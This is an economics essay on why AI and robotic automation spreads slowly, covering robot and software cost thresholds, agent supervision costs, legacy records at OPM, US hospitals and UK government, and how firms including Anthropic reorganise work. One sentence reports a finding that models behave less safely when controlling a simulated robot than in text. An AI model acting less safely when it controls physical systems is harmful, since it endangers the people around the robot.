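Anthropic calculates that if robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, as they have in the past, the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10%. After 40 years, a robot would cost 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%, of its original price, which is the 70% fall that Palihapitiya reports. At 15% a year the same fall would take about 7.5 years, and at 30% a year about 3.4.

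Anthropic's fastest scenario, in which costs fall up to four times as fast as before, reaches 10% around 2040. Costs in that scenario fall by an average of about 8% a year over 14 years. The projections hold wages constant. If each year pay rose by 1% relative to other prices and robots got 3% cheaper, the wait would shorten from 40 years to about 30. But workers who lose jobs to robots may accept lower pay elsewhere, which would make the remaining tasks harder to automate profitably.

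The share also rises unevenly. At the historical rate, the first 20% of the price fall takes about seven years and adds only half a percentage point. Most of the tasks become worth automating much later, after robots are far cheaper. Slow adoption over the next few years would therefore be weak evidence that adoption will stay slow.

Cheaper hardware alone can't cut the total cost of using ordinary industrial robots by 70%. The International Federation of Robotics values the world's industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. If that refers to the 542,000 robots that factories installed in 2024, the average is about $31,000 each. Spread over five years, that is roughly $6,200 a year, the cost of about 200 hours of work at $30 an hour. A free robot would save its buyer very little compared with the cost of designing the workplace around it and having people supervise it. This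 average doesn't show how prices are changing, and it mixes small arms with large ones.

With humanoids, the machine itself is still a large part of the cost, so mass production could make much more difference. Elon Musk told investors on October 21 that Tesla had begun early production on a line in Fremont, California, designed to make a million of its Optimus humanoids a year. Palihapitiya's calculation implies that the whole industry sold at most about 8,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, which a line running at that rate could build in less than three days. Reaching a million would take seven doublings. If each doubling cut the cost by 20%, as has happened with some manufactured goods, a humanoid would be almost 80% cheaper.

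But a production line may make fewer robots than it has the capacity for, and the firms that would buy the first few hundred thousand have to compare their cost with a worker's before the price has come down. Digit robots, among the few humanoids with paying customers, have worked a combined total of just over 65,000 hours in nearly three years, about as many as one full-time worker would in 31 years. Agility, which makes Digit, had net sales of $1.78 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140.2 million. Forecasts in this field also have a poor record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020.

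Robot purchases have grown steadily. The International Federation of Robotics puts the world's stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year, a rate at which it would double about every eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 11% more than in 2024. China had around 2 million of the world's industrial robots, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Shipments of professional service robots, which work outside manufacturing, grew faster, by 24% to almost 250,000, and transport and logistics was the largest use. The growth in logistics fits Anthropic's finding that warehouse work is highly exposed. Intuitive's surgical robots brought in about $10 billion last year, but surgeons still operate them. Hospitals buy them for what they add to the surgeon's work, so these sales are not evidence of cheaper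 labour.

The best reason to doubt the 40-year estimate is that AI can improve the other terms in the inequality. Figure, another maker of humanoids, says that it tested its robot in 30 homes the robot had never seen, and that training on videos of people raised the share of tasks it finished completely from 9% to 56%. If each attempt costs the same, the cost per finished task falls by 84% with no change in the robot's price. Hardware prices rarely fall that quickly. However, this is the company's own result, and a household would still have to deal with the other 44% of tasks.

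Setting robots up may also get cheaper. In August 2025, Anthropic's staff found that Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to an off-the-shelf robot dog by itself. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that less than a year later Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, completed every task that people had completed, and was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team. They add that language models are still far from solving robotics. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also cite tests in which OpenAI's general-purpose Astra model beat specialised robot models at handling objects. But they found that models behave less safely when controlling a simulated robot than in text, so buyers will probably have to pay for supervision for some time.

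Forty years seems too long, because that estimate extends a trend from before robots could use general-purpose models and assumes that AI won't change it. The parts of the cost that software can improve could fall by 30% a year. But reaching 10% of tasks in under four years would require hardware, installation, maintenance and supervision all to get cheaper at about that rate, and people still do much of the installation and repair.

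### Software has to pass the test as well

Software can cost more than the workers it would replace, even though copying it costs almost nothing. *Beyond AI exposure*, an influential study by Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), compared the cost of building and running computer vision systems, which interpret images, with the wages they would save. It concluded that American businesses would find it worthwhile to automate only 23% of the work that such systems could do, measured by wages.

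One example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000, who spend about 6% of their time checking by eye whether ingredients are good enough. A perfect system would save at most $14,400 a year, much less than it would cost a small business to develop and maintain one. This result dates from a period when firms usually had to train a separate model for each visual task. General-purpose models can now analyze a photograph of flour without special training, which removes much of the development cost. The bakery would still have to mount cameras, connect them to a system that can use the images, and decide who is responsible for a bad batch.

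*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how much difficulty varies across more than 420 tasks. It measures how many judgements each task requires and how many possible answers each judgement has. Checking whether 20 components work takes 20 judgements with two possible answers each. A zoologist identifying an animal makes only one judgement, but may have to choose among 500 species. The study counts only the time workers spend looking, so that it doesn't assume a vision system can do the rest of the job. Like the robot study, it relies on a language model for its initial estimates.

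The AI agents that firms deploy today cost close to nothing to buy, and the running cost is mainly the charge for tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies bill their customers. The investment firm Apollo (2026) argues that theoretical measures of exposure exceed actual use because they ignore this cost. Token costs can explain only part of the gap Anthropic found between theoretical and observed exposure, since legal limits and missing software matter too. For many office tasks, checking the agent's work costs more than the tokens.

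By August 2026, agents that Anthropic staff direct interactively were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. At $50 an hour, that reading would cost about $1,000 a week for each employee, whatever the price of tokens. In practice, employees have started building tools to monitor the agents' work. This lowers the cost of supervision, but the cost of errors may rise if the tools miss something.

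The balance between checking and errors can be worked out for a single task. Suppose that an agent's attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *c*, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and a person who does the task costs *h*. If every failure means that the person does the task after all, the agent is cheaper when

a + c + (1 − p)h < h, or p > (a + c) ÷ h

In an invented example, a person does a task for $40, and an agent uses $2 of tokens per attempt. If checking the result takes five minutes and costs $4, the agent saves money if it succeeds more than 15% of the time. If checking takes half an hour and costs $24, it has to succeed more than 65% of the time, and free tokens would lower that threshold only to 60%. The agent is less likely to save money on long tasks, because they usually take longer to check and because, as Appel and colleagues found, Claude's success rate falls as the time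 a person would need increases. The formula also favors the agent by assuming that the check catches every mistake.

Connecting an agent to a firm's records and rules is a fixed cost, like installing a robot. Suppose that connecting one to an accounts system and keeping it working costs $30,000 a year. A firm with 200 invoices a month would pay $12.50 per invoice, more than the $9.40 that Quadient gives for handling one manually. A firm with 100,000 invoices a month would pay 2.5 cents per invoice.

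## How slowly organisations make their processes readable by machines

How long it takes to connect software to a process depends largely on the organisation's records. If the records are complete and consistent, it may take days, but some organisations have spent decades getting their records to that point. The US government began trying to automate its employees' pension claims in 1987, and about 15% of new claims still arrived on paper in October 2026.

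### What software needs before it can run a process

Suppose a manufacturer wants software to pay for bolt deliveries. A person or device first has to record each delivery somewhere the software can read. If a warehouse worker notes a delivery only on a clipboard, the software can't distinguish it from one that never came, and will either withhold payment or pay without confirming that the bolts arrived.

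The record also needs separate fields for the order number, quantity and date. A conventional program can't compare a note such as "Rest of last week's bolts, two boxes short" with an order for 5,000 bolts. A language model can usually make sense of the note, though it may have to guess how many bolts a box holds.

A supplier needs the same identifier in every system. If the purchasing system lists a firm as Hansen Ltd and the accounts system lists it as J. Hansen & Sons, software that treats them as two suppliers may pay one bill twice, and software that merges two different firms called Hansen may pay the wrong one.

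The payment software must also read the warehouse's records, usually through an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. Where no such link exists, people copy the data across by hand. The *State of digital government review* (2025), by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, uses the term "digital veneer" for services like Pension Credit, a benefit for pensioners on low incomes. People can apply for it online, but caseworkers then re-enter the details in several separate older systems.

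Software also needs permission to act on what it reads. If it can read every record but can't release a payment, it can only recommend payments, and a person still has to approve each one.

Small failure rates add up when a process depends on several systems. If a payment depends on matching records in five systems, and each match succeeds 98% of the time independently of the others, only about 90% of payments (0.98⁵) go through without help. A firm with quite good systems can therefore still need people to handle about one payment in ten.

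### Using event logs to find out what a firm does

Written procedures tend to leave out the exceptions, so managers may not know how their own processes run. An event log, the list of recorded events from a process, can help them find out. Analysts group the events by case, sort them by time and count how often each activity directly follows another, a technique they call process mining. In an invented example, the log for 1,000 invoices contains three routes:

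| Route | Invoices |
|---|---|
| Received → matched → paid | 700 |
| Received → matched → price queried → matched → paid | 200 |
| Received → paid → matched | 100 |

The firm's official procedure might describe only the first route. But the firm matched 200 invoices a second time after somebody queried the price, and paid another 100 before matching them. The times in the log help to measure the delays. If the queried invoices took nine days longer than the others, correcting the price lists would probably save more time than matching invoices faster.

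The analysis can't recover what nobody recorded. If a clerk settles the price by telephone, the log contains only a gap between two events. The analyst also has to decide what counts as a case. If each order line is a case, the coatings company's rent appears as twelve payments for one order, which may look like a serious error, but they are ordinary payments when each invoice is a case. Software that runs the process could also mistake the rent for an error and block it.

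### Federal pensions in a Pennsylvania mine

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, has processed federal pensions in an underground mine in Boyers, Pennsylvania, since 1960. Its director, Scott Kupor, describes the old system in OPM's *Welcome to The Office*. A retiring employee filled in a paper form, the employer's human resources office and payroll provider each reviewed it by hand, then it went to the mine by post. A courier carried papers between the mine and Washington several times a week. In the mine, "runners" still fetch paper files when a pensioner has a question.

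*Federal Retirement Processing* (Melvin, 2013), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, recounts the attempts to replace this system. OPM spent eight years planning its first automated system and cancelled the programme in 1996. It started again in 1997, changed direction in 2001 and awarded contracts in 2006. The resulting system went live in February 2008, but OPM had suspended it by May because it did not work as expected. OPM abandoned the programme in February 2011.

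The work was complicated because staff had to follow more than 500 procedures, laws and regulations and use over 80 information systems with about 400 connections to other systems. But GAO mostly criticised OPM's management. OPM had not worked out which parts of the project depended on which others, had no regular way of tracking risks, and had no detailed plan for moving staff into their new jobs. A month before the 2008 launch, a major component failed to perform as intended in tests, and OPM cut the time for the remaining tests from five months to two and a half.

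Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since OPM planned to invest about $85 million in information technology in fiscal year 2013 alone. OPM later told GAO that further modernisation depended partly on funding. GAO replied in *Federal Retirement* (2019) that OPM could still have estimated the costs and timetable. As of March 2025, OPM had still not shown GAO a plan with these estimates.

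Progress was then much faster. A small team of engineers and designers rebuilt a stalled online application, released a basic version and kept improving it as people used it. It had handled about 500 retirements by May 2025 and more than 155,000 by the end of June 2026. OPM says that it now works from a single electronic record with retirees, their employers and payroll providers. On June 30 Kupor declared the "Last Day of Paper" and announced that more than 95% of retirement applications would be electronic.

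The share in October was 85%, according to OPM's *Retirement Processing Status* (2026). The earlier figures in this table come from FedSmith's *OPM Retirement Backlog Drops Below 50,000 for First Time Since November* (2026):

| Month in 2026 | New claims | Digital share | Average days, digital claims | Average days, all claims | Claims waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 31,240 | 50% | 34 | 71 | 65,237 |
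| March | 14,759 | 60% | 39 | 60 | 55,681 |
| April | 11,940 | 73% | 50 | 78 | 49,888 |
| October | 10,329 | 85% | 59 | 73 | 10,606 |

In October, OPM took an average of 59 days to process a digital claim and 150 to process a paper one. The new form probably explains only part of that difference. Digital claims took longer as more people applied online, while the average for all claims was about the same in October as in February. The first digital claims that staff finished can't have waited long, because every claim in a new channel is recent, whereas the paper claims included old ones that had been waiting for months. The simplest cases may also have moved online first.

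The shrinking backlog is better evidence of improvement, though it also depends on how many people retire and how many staff process their claims. In September 2026 it fell to 8,814, its first time below 10,000 in at least 14 years of published data, according to My Federal Retirement's *OPM Retirement Backlog Falls Below 10,000 in September 2026* (2026). Government Executive (2025) reports that OPM had earlier reduced the backlog by using new technology and adding staff at busy times, and that it grew through much of 2025 despite the new online form. That year the government was encouraging employees to leave. By October 2026, OPM was receiving a third as many new claims as in February.

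### Hospitals that still use fax machines

American hospitals moved from paper to electronic records much faster. Only 9% had adopted them in 2008. In February 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals, clinics and physicians more than $30 billion to adopt electronic records, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*. To get the money, they had to use certified software and meet standards for how they used it. From 2015, clinicians who did not take part lost some of their payments from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, according to *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program*.

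Adoption of electronic health records among US hospitals had reached 83.8% by 2015, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*, and by 2024 it was 99%. The most likely reason it rose so fast is the combination of subsidies, penalties and a common set of requirements.

Hospitals have made less progress in using each other's records. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73% of hospitals in 2025 used mail or fax at least sometimes to send summaries of patients' care to other providers, and 80% to receive them. Both figures were slightly higher than in 2018. The share that often sent summaries this way fell from 40% in 2018 to 30% in 2023, according to ASTP, the federal office for health technology, but was back at 40% in 2025. Only 50–60% of hospitals answer the survey,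 so some of these changes may reflect which ones responded.

Over the same seven years, the share of hospitals that sent summaries through national electronic networks rose from 35% to 75%. Hospitals have evidently added electronic channels without giving up the fax, possibly because some of the providers they deal with can't use anything else. In the 2025 survey, at most 45% of hospitals could exchange usable, structured records with most long-term care facilities in either direction, compared with up to 71% for exchanges with other hospitals. HITECH's subsidies went to hospitals, clinics and physicians, which may help explain why other providers are behind.

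Patel and colleagues list seven technical obstacles to exchanging data, such as the need for custom-built connections and the difficulty of identifying the same patient in two systems. Fewer hospitals rated each obstacle a major barrier in 2025 than in 2023, but at least two thirds still rated each one a barrier of some kind.

A record that arrives electronically may still be of little use. According to ASTP, more hospitals sent, received and looked up patient information electronically between 2023 and 2025, but the share that integrated it into their own records did not change, and was 79% in 2025. Only 13% of family physicians said that medication information from elsewhere often arrived automatically and was easy to find and reconcile with their own records. More than 40% said that they or their staff put substantial effort into getting information from outside organisations, for example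 by scanning documents.

Insurance paperwork has taken even longer. Insurers often ask for clinical notes or test results before they pay a claim, and in 1996 Congress required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to adopt a standard for sending these documents electronically. HHS proposed one in 2005 but dropped it after commenters argued that the technology was immature and the industry wasn't ready. Congress then set a deadline of January 2014, but HHS didn't adopt a standard until March 2026, in *Administrative Simplification; Adoption of Standards for Health Care Claims Attachments Transactions* (2026). Insurers and providers have until May 2028 to comply, almost 32 years after the original law.

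HHS expects the standard to save $782 million a year and cost $478 million, a net gain of about $304 million. CMS (2026), the HHS agency that runs Medicare, gives only the $782 million figure in its press release. Even the net gain would have justified acting sooner, but no insurer or hospital could obtain it alone, because the savings depend on both sides using the same format. HHS left out documents for prior authorisation, the approval that insurers require before some treatments, because commenters warned that its proposal might not fit with other rules and standards.

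### Eleven British strategies in 25 years

The UK government launched 11 cross-government digital strategies in the 25 years to 2023, according to the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023). The main criminal records database, which all front-line police forces still used, dated from 1974. In a January 2025 review of the public sector, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found that 47% of central government services and 45% of NHS services still had no digital route.

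Services that are online at the front end can still involve a lot of paper. The UK agency that licenses drivers and vehicles has more than 80% of its services online but still processes 45,000 letters a day. Old systems also seem to be accumulating faster than departments can replace them. DSIT estimates that 28% of central government systems were outdated in 2024, up from 26% a year earlier, though most public bodies keep no full register of their outdated systems.

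Some of these problems come from a shortage of money. DSIT calculates that the public sector spends about 30% less on technology than comparable organisations, and 28% of the outdated systems in the highest risk category have no funding for repairs. Budgets also favour new programmes over maintaining existing systems. DSIT also blames the way government works. Public bodies mostly build their own systems, and in 2021 the government had 44 accounts and other ways for people to prove their identity. Leaders of public bodies get little reward for improving these systems, and nobody measures digital performance consistently.

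The identity problem has since improved. By March 2026, 13.2 million people had proved their identity through a single sign-on system, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2026). Under a new roadmap the government published in January 2026, public bodies will have to adopt APIs and common data standards, starting with the basic facts about a person, as Global Government Forum's *UK government roadmap outlines next steps for digital transformation* reports.

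It is too early to tell whether this plan will do better than the earlier ones. In its first three months, the government started a redesign project with the driver licensing agency but moved some other work to the summer, and it had not yet published measures of whether services were improving (UK government, *Roadmap quarterly report*, 2026). After six months, officials were still trying to get a fuller view of where departments use outdated technology (Civil Service World, *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?*). The National Audit Office has also warned that a separate plan for departments to share back-office systems may fall short, citing uncertain commitment from departments, pressure on funding and trouble integrating systems (Horton, *NAO warns shared services strategy may fall short of promised benefits*, 2026).

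Britain has also automated one process quickly. After Brexit, the Home Office needed to check that EU citizens who applied to stay lived in the country. Its policy and digital staff designed the scheme together with the tax and benefits departments, and they automated residency checks for more than 6 million people. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology credits planning for digital delivery from the start.

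### When money is enough

Money helped most where one organisation could solve the problem alone. A hospital can use an electronic records system whatever its neighbours do, and HITECH's subsidies quickly got hospitals to adopt them. The subsidies did less to help hospitals exchange records, because exchange depends on systems they don't control. Claims documents lacked an agreed format for decades despite a legal mandate. OPM had a budget but went most of four decades without a workable plan.

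Firms that trade with each other are in a similar position to the hospitals. In the EU, 89% of large firms and 41% of small ones use ERP software. If they traded at random, both sides would have the software in about 79% of dealings between two large firms, 36% between a large firm and a small one, and 17% between two small firms. Even when both sides have it, their systems may not be able to exchange an invoice. A firm that has put its own records in order may therefore go on receiving PDFs and paper for years.

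### Can AI use the records as they are?

Perhaps organisations no longer need to do most of this work. They planned much of it when software could use only structured data. Current models can read scanned forms, and agents can operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. An agent could in principle copy a Pension Credit application into each of the old systems without anyone building an API. It could also turn a faxed medication list into structured data.

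This argument is most convincing for reading old paper records. The mine in Pennsylvania still holds about 400 million pages. Earlier estimates for digitising them were as high as $200 million, or 50 cents a page, over five to ten years. Kupor now expects the work to cost a fraction of that and to take as little as a few years. But he credits his team's thinking and doesn't mention AI models. The forecast also comes from an agency that announced 95% digital applications but had reached only 85% four months later.

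A model that reads documents better still can't supply information that nobody recorded. Incomplete applications were one of the three causes of delay that OPM gave GAO, and Kupor says a missing item could add 30 to 60 days. A model can notice that a payroll record is missing, but it can't be certain what the record would have contained. OPM's solution is for employees and their human resources offices to complete the application before the employee leaves. This changes who does the work and when, and it would have helped even with paper forms.

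Checking a model's work also requires reliable records. Suppose a pension claim has 40 fields and a model reads each one correctly 99.9% of the time. About 4% of claims would contain at least one mistake, or about 3,900 claims a year if OPM receives 100,000. If the employer's payroll system holds the same facts electronically, software can compare them with the model's reading and catch most of these errors. If the scanned page is the only record, a second model can reread it, but rereading won't reveal that the employee wrote down the wrong starting date.

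Matching records has the same limit. A model may be better than older software at recognising that two differently spelled names belong to one patient, because it can weigh the address, date of birth and medical history. But some matches will remain uncertain, and a wrong one could put one person's allergies into another's file. A shared identifier removes most of that uncertainty, but organisations have to agree on one first.

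However an agent gets access to a system, the organisation also has to decide what it may approve and who answers for its mistakes. More capable models don't remove the need for these decisions. An agent that works through an employee's screen normally uses that employee's login, so it can do whatever the employee can, and the event log may record its actions as the employee's. An API can give it narrower permissions, such as reading every claim but approving only those below a certain amount. OPM's first planned use of AI agents in customer service is to answer the telephone and deal with common problems. OPM's fastest route to a pension, which may give immediate approval, is open only to applicants who meet set criteria.

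There is little direct evidence on how much preparation agents can save. Appel and colleagues found more automation where businesses had connected Claude directly to their software than on Claude's website and apps. The connections may have caused the difference, but the figures don't prove it, because firms probably build connections for tasks they already intend to automate.

Screen-using agents will probably be most useful as a temporary link between systems that an organisation can't yet afford to replace. They could also improve the organisation's records if it has them log each step. But an agent that hides the inconvenience of an old system also gives the organisation less reason to replace it, and while that system stays in use, any change to its screens may break the link.

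## Why work has to be rearranged before automation pays

Even with good records and a working connection, a firm can automate a step and gain almost nothing from it. Suppose two people in a legal department each draft 10 contracts a week, and a senior lawyer checks and signs all 20. AI then doubles the drafters' speed, so they produce 40 a week. The lawyer can still check only 20, so the department finishes no more than before, and the backlog grows by 20 contracts a week. If one drafter spent half of each week checking contracts, and did it as fast as the lawyer, the department could draft and check 30 a week, 50% more than before.

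That change is harder than installing the software. The drafter needs authority to sign, and someone has to decide who is to blame if the drafter approves a bad contract. The lawyer loses a task that only senior people used to do, and may reasonably worry that a junior colleague will miss things. The department could instead keep producing 20 contracts a week and get rid of one drafter, but then the drafters have good reason not to help with the project.

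### Factories built around a steam engine

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Three years later Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that an observer in 1900 could have been just as puzzled by electricity. The light bulb dates from 1879, and London and New York had generating stations by 1881. Yet electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the turn of the century, according to an essay on David's work, *the dynamo the computer and chatgpt*.

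The factory buildings were a large part of the problem. According to HNN, a history website, steam-powered manufacturers built their factories on several floors around one huge engine, with drive belts that all ran at the same speed. They had to put machines where the belts could reach them, even if that meant moving the product back and forth between floors.

Many of the first manufacturers to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but the larger gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Manufacturers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter, single-story buildings, and stop one machine for repair while the others ran. Getting those gains required a new factory and a new way of working in it. An owner whose old factory still ran well had little reason to scrap it, and David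 thought this explained most of the delay.

Electricity from power companies became much cheaper relative to other goods after about 1914, and in the 1920s manufacturers built many new plants and could design them around electric motors. Motors reached half of factory power around 1920, some 40 years after the first generating stations. Productivity growth in American manufacturing then rose sharply, and David found that the growth of motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the increase. This is only a correlation, and industries that bought many motors probably modernised in other ways too. Still, we would expect the same pattern if much of the gain came from redesigning the factory.

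### A telephone network built around its operators

AT&T, the largest American firm for most of the 20th century, took even longer to automate a single task. In the 1880s, inventors developed a mechanical switch that could connect telephone calls. AT&T began to replace its operators only in the late 1910s, and the whole change took nearly a century (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). The company must have had a motive, since operators had once made up more than half of its workforce.

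An operator's main task was to connect a caller's line to the number the caller asked for, but switching calls affected nearly everything else AT&T did. Operators also recorded long-distance calls so that the company could charge for them, and helped callers who had the wrong number. Before a machine could take over, customers needed telephones with dials and had to learn to use them. The company needed numbers that a switch could interpret and another way to record charges. Feigenbaum and Gross describe the operators as the "fulcrum" of a production system that had grown up around them. AT&T could start automating only after it had adapted both the switches and its own organisation.

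Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, partly because an automatic exchange was a large fixed cost, like the packing machine in the small workshop, and partly because connecting calls by hand gets harder as a network grows. A thousand customers can form about 500,000 pairs, and 10,000 can form about 50 million. In a large city, a call often had to pass through two operators. AT&T therefore extended automation as the switches improved and its service areas grew. *Answering the Call of Automation*, by Feigenbaum and Gross, reports that the largest wave came between 1920 and 1940, when automatic switching replaced operators in over half of the American network.

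These two cases are useful as evidence of what caused the delay. In both, a machine that could do the central task existed decades before it was profitable to use widely, and much of the work in between was on everything around the machine. The cases are a poorer guide to how long AI will take, because they are famous partly for being so slow, and because firms can change software much faster than they can rebuild factories or put a dial on every telephone.

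### What happened at 58 companies

For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026), Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory conducted 66 interviews with people at 58 American firms that use Claude, including law firms, trucking companies, hedge funds, century-old manufacturers and AI start-ups. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose the firms for variety, so the results are not estimates for the whole economy. All the firms are Anthropic's customers, and most of the evidence on how well AI worked comes from the interviewees' own accounts.

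Automation can fail even when the software is easy to build, as it did at one law firm. After a senior developer there had automated the mailroom, the firm asked for a system to check for conflicts of interest, such as a new client who is suing an existing one. In less than a week, the developer built an agent that took lawyers' requests in ordinary language and ran the relevant software. But the new procedure sent complex cases that lawyers used to handle to the staff who ran the conflict checks. Those staff objected, and the firm shelved the agent and returned to the old procedure, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report, 自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026). The agent would have saved the lawyers time partly by moving their hardest cases to other people, which helps the firm only if those people can do the work better or more cheaply.

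An accountant at another firm used AI to write a program that checks 401(k) plans, a type of American workplace pension. The program confirms that an employer's contributions went into the right investment funds, which could otherwise take 80 hours because the records are spread across dozens of systems and service providers. Colleagues liked the prototype, but the firm still needed an outside contractor to build the official version, and months later nobody was using it in real work. AI had let an accountant do a programmer's job for a while, but nobody at the firm had the job of maintaining the program and dealing with its mistakes.

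Other firms ran into the same problem earlier. The operations director of a large law firm wanted to build a recruitment dashboard with AI, but gave up after comparing the cost of maintaining it with the price of a ready-made product, $30 to $100 a month. An equipment manufacturer found that AI could easily translate its product's interface into 10 languages at almost no cost. It dropped the feature because it had no customer service staff who spoke them, and selling in those languages would have required a different support department. Both examples come from a Chinese article about the interviews, 虎嗅's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026).

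People who save time with AI sometimes create work for others. Interviewees described "Claude grenades", long AI-generated documents that heavy users send to colleagues. One employee sent the IT team seven pages of instructions. Suppose writing a request takes one minute instead of 20, but five recipients each spend 10 minutes working out what it means instead of two. The sender saves 19 minutes and could truthfully report a large productivity gain, but the recipients lose 40 minutes in total.

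Incentives can block automation even when the tool works and everyone has the right role. One company introduced an agent that compares applications with company policy before a human reviewer decides. Managers hoped that each reviewer would handle twice as many cases, and that the company could cut the following year's planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. Some reviewers could now finish a case in two minutes, but others still took more than 10. For the reviewers, working faster would mean more cases and fewer colleagues. A manager asked how to motivate them to do twice the work even if they were able to, and the company considered offering gift cards.

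Experts have an even stronger reason to hold back, since a firm often needs them to write the agent's instructions and judge its results. One interviewee compared cooperating with such a project to building one's own coffin. Employees who automate their work on their own may keep quiet about it. A law firm assistant wrote better letters with AI than his colleagues did, but refused to share his method even after two partners asked. An executive at another company believed employees were hiding that they saved 10 hours a week because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs.

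The interviews suggest why they might. Among the uses of AI for which interviewees said clearly whether and where there was a benefit, 虎嗅 reports this split:

| Main benefit | Share of uses |
|---|---|
| More or better output for the firm | 55% |
| Lower costs | 19% |
| Direct benefit to workers | 7% |

In most of the 7%, work became less tedious or more pleasant. Workers got more time off in only 1% of uses. These percentages count uses, so a small spreadsheet tool counts as much as a system that changed a whole department. They may also understate the benefit to workers, because an employee who secretly finishes early has little reason to tell a researcher, even in an anonymous interview.

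Hidden gains also help explain why individuals can report saving a lot of time while their employers see little benefit. Peck quotes Brian Elliott, an executive in residence at the consulting firm Charter, who has found that pattern at almost every company. If an employee saves 10 hours and spends them walking the dog, the employee is better off but the firm's output is unchanged. If the employee spends them sending more drafts to an overworked manager, nobody gains much.

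The uses that interviewees found most valuable often involved changing people's roles. Some firms combined the work of product managers, designers, developers and testers in one job, so one person could take a product through several stages without handing it over. A project manager at a construction company used to phone every building site each morning and turn the answers into daily reports for clients. An agent now does that, and the manager spends the time discussing more important matters with clients. One law firm no longer needs junior lawyers to write some documents from scratch, so it has them review the AI's drafts alongside senior lawyers, who can teach them what a good draft looks like.

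This doesn't prove the reorganisation caused the gains. Firms are more likely to redesign jobs around an AI system that already works well, and people who have gone through a difficult reorganisation may want to believe it was worth it. The failures are stronger evidence, because in several the firm had a working tool but abandoned or neglected it for reasons that had little to do with the software.

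Most firms seem to be making the change gradually. Two thirds of the firms said that AI had led them to hire less, more often by growing without adding staff than by not replacing people who left. Only two had eliminated jobs and laid people off because of automation, though five had dismissed employees who refused to use AI. Relying on departures avoids conflict but is slow. If 10% of a department's staff leave each year, halving the department this way would take between six and seven years.

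Contractors were easier to cut. Nine firms reduced outside work in areas such as software development, customer service and law, and one financial company dropped more than 100 overseas data and development contractors. This may be because firms had already reorganised the work in order to outsource it. To outsource a task, a firm has to separate it from the rest of its work, specify what it wants and decide how to check the result. Giving the task to an AI agent takes much the same preparation.

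### When agents wait for people

Anthropic has gone further than most firms in reorganising around agents. In the study of its workforce, Wilmers and colleagues used employment records, calendars, internal messages, data on AI use and 17 interviews, among other sources. Agents first worked more hours than employees in March 2026. Five months later, agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, not counting the agents that run on their own. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents produce.

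In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Since then, the company's software engineers' code commits (the individual changes they save to a shared program) have risen fivefold in six months, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Sales representatives also close more sales each, and the company processes more contracts. Wilmers and colleagues found that the same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, which makes it less likely that the gains came merely from hiring better people.

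Agents now spend 80% of the elapsed time in sessions with Claude waiting for a person to respond, so an agent that worked twice as fast would shorten such a session by only 10%. The share of interactive sessions that employees spend on "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them, rose from 10% to 22%. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Some of that increase must come from growth, since Anthropic tripled in size over the year, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. But meeting time rose by 16% even among technical staff who don't manage anyone, and agents can do less to speed up a discussion about what to build.

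The waiting time is not necessarily a problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent, unlike an idle employee, draws no salary, and a person may sensibly start six tasks before lunch and check the results afterwards. The delay matters only if the results are urgent or people can't keep up with them. The half-week that non-technical employees would need just to read their agents' output is better evidence of a limit.

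Anthropic has been able to move people as their tasks change. One team wrote short texts for the company's website, including the greetings on Claude's home page, until it handed that work to AI this spring and began writing instructions and tests for Claude. In 2026, employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in any given month than in 2025. Anthropic has also changed whom it hires, with the junior share of technical hires falling from 27% to 9% since early 2025.

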